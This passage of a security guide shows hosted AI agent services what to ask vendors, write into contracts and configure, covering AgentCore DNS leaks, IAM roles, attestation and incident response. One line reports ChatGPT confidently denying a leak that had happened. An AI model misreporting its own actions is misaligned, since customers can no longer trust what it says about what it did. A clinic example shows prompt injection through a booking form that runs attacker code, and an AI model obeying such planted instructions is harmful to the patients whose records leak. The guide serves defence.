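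Vendors can list their answers in STAR for AI, the Cloud Security Alliance's (CSA) public registry. Early submitters included Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026). CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains that Level 1 is the vendor's own assessment, with no outside audit. A "Valid-AI-ted" badge means software has scored those answers.

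STAR for AI Level 2 now requires an independent assessment. But when it launched in November 2025, it combined an ISO 42001 certificate with the vendor's own questionnaire and the automated score, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. A buyer who sees a Level 2 badge should ask when the vendor earned it and whether a person tested the AI controls.

The AICPA has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a new certification for AI systems and agents. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks. A buyer should treat that claim as advertising until it can read completed reports.

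On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline. It is too early to say whether the auditors will examine data leaks or whether customers will see the results. The agreement does not include Microsoft or Amazon, so it does not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot or Amazon Bedrock.

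### Do questionnaires improve security?

Many security staff think these checks produce paperwork and very little security. The allegations against Delve, a startup that helps companies prepare for audits, support this view. According to the trade site Corporate Compliance Insights, a group of anonymous former customers alleged that Delve had fabricated audit reports for hundreds of clients, and that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports the group examined were nearly identical. Delve disputes parts of the claims, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. If the allegations are true, buyers who only checked that a vendor had one of these reports learned nothing from it about the vendor's security.

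The sceptics are largely right about long questionnaires. Reviewing all 320 answers to the CSA's questionnaire would take about 27 hours at five minutes each, and at Level 1 the vendor writes all the answers itself. By contrast, Gebala found the DNS leak in AgentCore's VPC mode in six hours, with $0.08 in cloud charges. He is a specialist, but a customer's developer could repeat the main test in an afternoon.

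But customers can't test how quickly a vendor patches its drivers or how long it keeps its logs, so they have to ask. A written answer also gives them a record to rely on if it proves false. About ten questions are enough for most buyers, if each could change a decision. For example, a clinic whose vendor won't say what traffic can leave its sandbox should keep patient records out of it.

### In the contract

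The law requires some notices, but a standard contract may require no more. A customer with bargaining power should ask the vendor to report confirmed access to the customer's data within 24 or 48 hours, whether or not the data is personal. It should also ask for a dated notice of any repaired flaw that exposed its data. If the vendor answers "We notify customers where required by law", that is worrying because it leaves out most of the leaks that researchers have demonstrated.

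The customer's right to test should include trying to move fake data out of its own account. The customer also needs logs of the outside addresses contacted, the domain names looked up and the tools used, ideally kept for a year. AgentCore's leak stayed open for more than seven months after the first report, so 90 days of logs would have missed most of that time.

AWS changed what its customers could rely on when it revised its description of Sandbox mode, but few contracts deal with changes to documentation. A good clause requires the vendor to give notice before weakening a security promise and lets the customer leave without penalty if the promise is weakened. The exit terms should also cover returning the customer's data and deleting any remaining copies.

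Small customers rarely get to negotiate any of this, but they have partial substitutes:

| Term | What a large customer can ask for | What a small customer can realistically get |
|---|---|---|
| Breach notice | A deadline in hours and a named contact | The vendor's standard data-protection terms |
| Notice of repaired flaws | A dated notice naming the logs searched | Public bulletins, if the vendor publishes them |
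| Right to test | Written permission, perhaps with a test account | Whatever the public testing rules allow |
| Logs | A year of outbound traffic records | The logs included in its plan, which it can export every month |
| Changed documentation | 30 days' notice | Its own dated copies of the important pages |
| Exit | A penalty-free exit and confirmed deletion | A monthly plan and an export that it has tried out |

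AWS offers plain-text versions of its documentation pages, so a customer can easily keep copies and use a short script to compare this month's text with last month's.

Regulated customers can often get better contract terms than their size would suggest. DORA requires EU financial firms to include rights of access and audit in their contracts for critical services. In the United States, HIPAA requires a clinic to have a written agreement with any supplier that handles patient data, and large cloud providers offer a standard one. A supplier that refuses to sign is unsuitable for handling those records.

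### Configuring the service

#### AgentCore's network modes

AgentCore shows how much can depend on a customer's settings. The table combines Gebala's tests of 26 April 2026 with Sonrai Security's later finding about storage:

| Setup | Does code get answers for outside names? | Other ways out | Customer's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | The whole internet | None |
| Sandbox | No, since AWS's April repair | Other organisations' S3 storage, if its owners allow it | None |
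| VPC without a DNS firewall | Yes | Whatever the private network allows | Building the network |
| VPC with a DNS firewall and restricted storage access | Only approved names | Approved services | Building the network and maintaining the lists |

The gap in VPC mode comes from the default resolver in AWS's private networks, so it probably still exists. A customer should repeat the test because AWS can change the service at any time.

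AWS's guidance makes this gap easy to miss. The security best practices in *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* recommend narrow connection rules and traffic logs, but not a DNS firewall. For the Code Interpreter, the guide also recommends private subnets with a NAT gateway, which gives a private network outbound internet access. A customer who chose VPC mode for isolation should leave out the gateway.

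AWS also offers an automatic compliance check, described in *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, that fails any custom interpreter in Public or Sandbox mode. An interpreter in VPC mode passes even without a DNS firewall, so the check can pass a setup that leaks and fail one in which AWS has closed the DNS leak.

#### Closing the remaining paths

The DNS firewall costs $0.60 per million lookups, according to Gebala. Optional rules that try to detect tunnelling add $0.16 an hour, or about $117 a month, but a short list of approved names makes them largely unnecessary. AWS's *Network architecture* describes an observation mode that helps an administrator learn which names the code needs, but the leak remains open until the administrator switches to enforcement.

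A DNS firewall can't stop code that connects directly to an IP address, but those connections fail if the private network has no route to the internet. If the code needs to reach some websites, an AWS article reproduced in HKU SPACE's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* recommends combining the DNS firewall with a filter on site names.

Storage access needs a separate restriction. A private network reaches S3 through an endpoint, and AWS's VPC guide shows how to limit that endpoint to a named bucket. This addresses the path through other organisations' storage, which Sandbox mode leaves open. VPC mode with a DNS firewall and a restricted endpoint is therefore the safest choice for confidential records. Sandbox mode is reasonable for less sensitive work, and much safer than an incompletely configured private network.

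#### Permissions

If the network controls fail, how much an attacker can take depends on the interpreter's role. BeyondTrust found that the role in AWS's starter toolkit could read all the account's stored files and secrets. In a second article on AgentCore, Unit 42 reported that the toolkit's default role also let one compromised agent read other agents' memories, run code in any interpreter and download the software images of unrelated programs. AWS told Unit 42 that the roles the toolkit creates automatically "should never be used in a production system".

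AWS has since changed its guidance. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* recommends a newer tool for new projects. The newer sample roles in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* give no access to S3 files, DynamoDB databases or stored secrets. But one lets an agent download every software image in the account's registry for that region, so it still needs narrowing. An agent launched with the old toolkit keeps its original role until the customer replaces that role.

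An interpreter should have its own role. BeyondTrust points out that AgentCore's parts can all use the same role, so a developer can easily give the interpreter a role meant for another part. AWS adds that the role should have no more privileges than the people who can use the tool. Otherwise, a receptionist could get the interpreter to open files she isn't allowed to read.

AWS recommends building narrower roles from records of the permissions an agent has used, and setting a ceiling on permissions that later edits can't exceed. Sonrai Security's *AWS Bedrock Agent Permissions* suggests removing any permission that has gone unused for 60 to 90 days. That is a sensible default, but it will break a job that runs once a year, so someone should check for infrequent jobs first.

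#### Connectors and tests

With a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot, the customer mainly controls which accounts are connected. Staff who only use the assistant to draft text don't need to connect a mailbox. Staff who do need to connect one should give the assistant read-only access if the product offers that, and turn on restrictions such as Lockdown Mode when their work allows. An administrator can also block custom assistants made by unknown builders.

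Customers can then run a small egress test, within the vendor's rules. The tester looks up a random name from the sandbox, under a domain the customer owns, and checks whether the query reached the customer's name server. The same lookup from a laptop serves as a control. The server's log is more reliable than any error message in the sandbox. In BeyondTrust's first test, the command appeared to fail, but the query had already arrived.

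The tester should also try to upload a dummy file to a second storage account, and repeat both tests after any change to the settings. AgentCore customers need to include the built-in interpreter in these tests. Gebala found that it appears in the web console but not in the list that audit scripts request, so a script can report that a company has no interpreters while staff are using one.

### A clinic's sandbox

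Suppose a clinic with 38,000 patients uses a hosted sandbox to chart missed appointments. Each month a clerk uploads a spreadsheet covering 1,900 patients to a storage bucket. The bucket still holds three years of older spreadsheets, covering 21,000 patients in all. The same cloud account contains every patient's letters and laboratory results, a billing database and the password for the booking system.

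An attacker types hidden instructions into the comment field of the clinic's online booking form. They end up in the spreadsheet, and the assistant runs the attacker's code in the sandbox.

| | Toolkit-style broad role | One-bucket role | Current-file role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose records the code can read | 38,000 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Type of record | Letters, results, bills and appointments | Three years of appointments | One month's appointments |
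| Stored passwords | All | None | None |
| Data it can change | The billing database | Any appointment file | The folder for finished charts |

The one-bucket role follows AWS's example of properly limited permissions, which allows reading and writing throughout a single bucket. It protects the laboratory results and passwords but still exposes more than half the patients, because the clinic never moved its old files. The example doesn't include permission to list the bucket's contents, so the attacker would have to guess the file names, which is easy if every file is named after its month.

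The current-file role exposes 5% of the patients. The clinic could also replace names with numbers before uploading, since a chart of missed appointments doesn't need names. Someone could still recognise a patient from an unusual appointment, but a stolen file would be far less useful.

With narrow access, the manager's three-year trend chart will fail until somebody grants temporary access to the older files. The clinic might need that once or twice a year, a small inconvenience for keeping 36,100 other patients' records out of reach the rest of the time.

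### Questions about chips

The chip maker knows which products a flaw affects, which version fixes it, whether the fix removes the flaw or only makes it harder to exploit, and which attacks it considers out of scope. The cloud provider knows which driver version is installed, whether error correction and the IOMMU are on, whether the GPU's memory is cleared between customers, and who can open the servers.

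A company that only buys an AI service has no contract with the platform vendor's suppliers, so it should send its questions to the vendor. "We follow NVIDIA's recommendations" is a weak answer unless it comes with a version number and an installation date.

#### Reading a security bulletin

A bulletin is easier to understand if the reader starts with the affected component instead of the score. For example, a customer renting a virtual machine has to rely on the cloud provider to fix a flaw in the vGPU manager, but usually has to install the update themselves if the flaw is in the driver inside the virtual machine.

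The next step is to compare the installed version with the corrected one and check whether the update also requires changing a setting, as AMD's fix for leftover GPU memory does. A "local" rating in the vulnerability's score is no reason to delay the update on shared hardware. Makers also revise their bulletins, so it is worth checking them again a few weeks later.

#### Verifying attestation

A customer who pays for confidential computing should have its own software check the attestation before it sends any data:

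1. The customer's software sends a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
2. The processor and the GPU each return a signed statement that includes the number.
3. The software checks both signatures against the makers' certificates and confirms that the makers have not revoked them.
4. It compares the reported firmware and software with the versions the customer approved, and rejects a machine in debugging mode.
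5. If every check passes, it sends the data over a connection whose encryption key is tied to the attested machine.

The customer should also try the attestation check on a machine running a slightly altered version of the software. If the data still goes through, the check isn't working. A "verified" label on the cloud provider's dashboard should worry the customer, since the provider is the party that attestation is meant to check.

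Attestation can't rule out an attack such as TEE.fail by someone who can open the server. The provider's SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit can help, because auditors examine locks, visitor records and staff access. The customer should confirm that the audit covered the building that houses the servers it uses.

### When someone announces a flaw

Preparation saves the most time on the first day. One person should know where the logs are and have the authority to switch off a feature without waiting for a meeting.

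**On the first day:**

- Record when the company learned of the flaw, since legal deadlines may depend on it.
- Find out who uses the affected feature, including any built-in version that scripts miss.
- Switch the feature off, or disconnect its accounts, unless the vendor has confirmed a complete repair.
- Save the company's own logs before they expire, and ask the vendor in writing to preserve its records.
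- Replace any passwords and keys that the feature could read, once the leak is closed or the feature is off.
- Ask the vendor when the flaw began, when the repair was complete and which logs it searched.

**In the first week:**

- List the data that the feature could reach while the flaw was open, using the permissions in force at the time.
- Search the records of name lookups, network connections and file access for anything unusual.
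- Decide with a lawyer whether to notify anyone, and write down the reasons. Some deadlines expire within 72 hours, so this may not wait until the end of the week.
- Repeat the egress test before switching the feature back on.
- Set a reminder to check for new variants a month later.

A customer can't rely on the assistant to report whether it leaked anything. In Check Point Research's test, ChatGPT confidently denied a leak that had happened. The customer's own logs are better evidence. In a private AWS network, DNS query logs show the names that code looked up, and flow logs show the addresses it contacted. But neither would show a request that the vendor's own servers made, such as the Bing requests in the Copilot attacks.

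No small company can do all this for each of the 114 flaws in a single NVIDIA announcement. The full list makes sense when a flaw could have let an outsider read the company's data. For an ordinary driver update, the company can just ask the operator for an installation date.

If the vendor doesn't provide dates within a week, the customer should assume the longest possible exposure and leave the feature off for its most sensitive work. The clinic could then list the exposed data in a few minutes if it had used the current-file role and recorded its monthly uploads. With the broad role, it would have to assume that an attacker could have read every record in the account.
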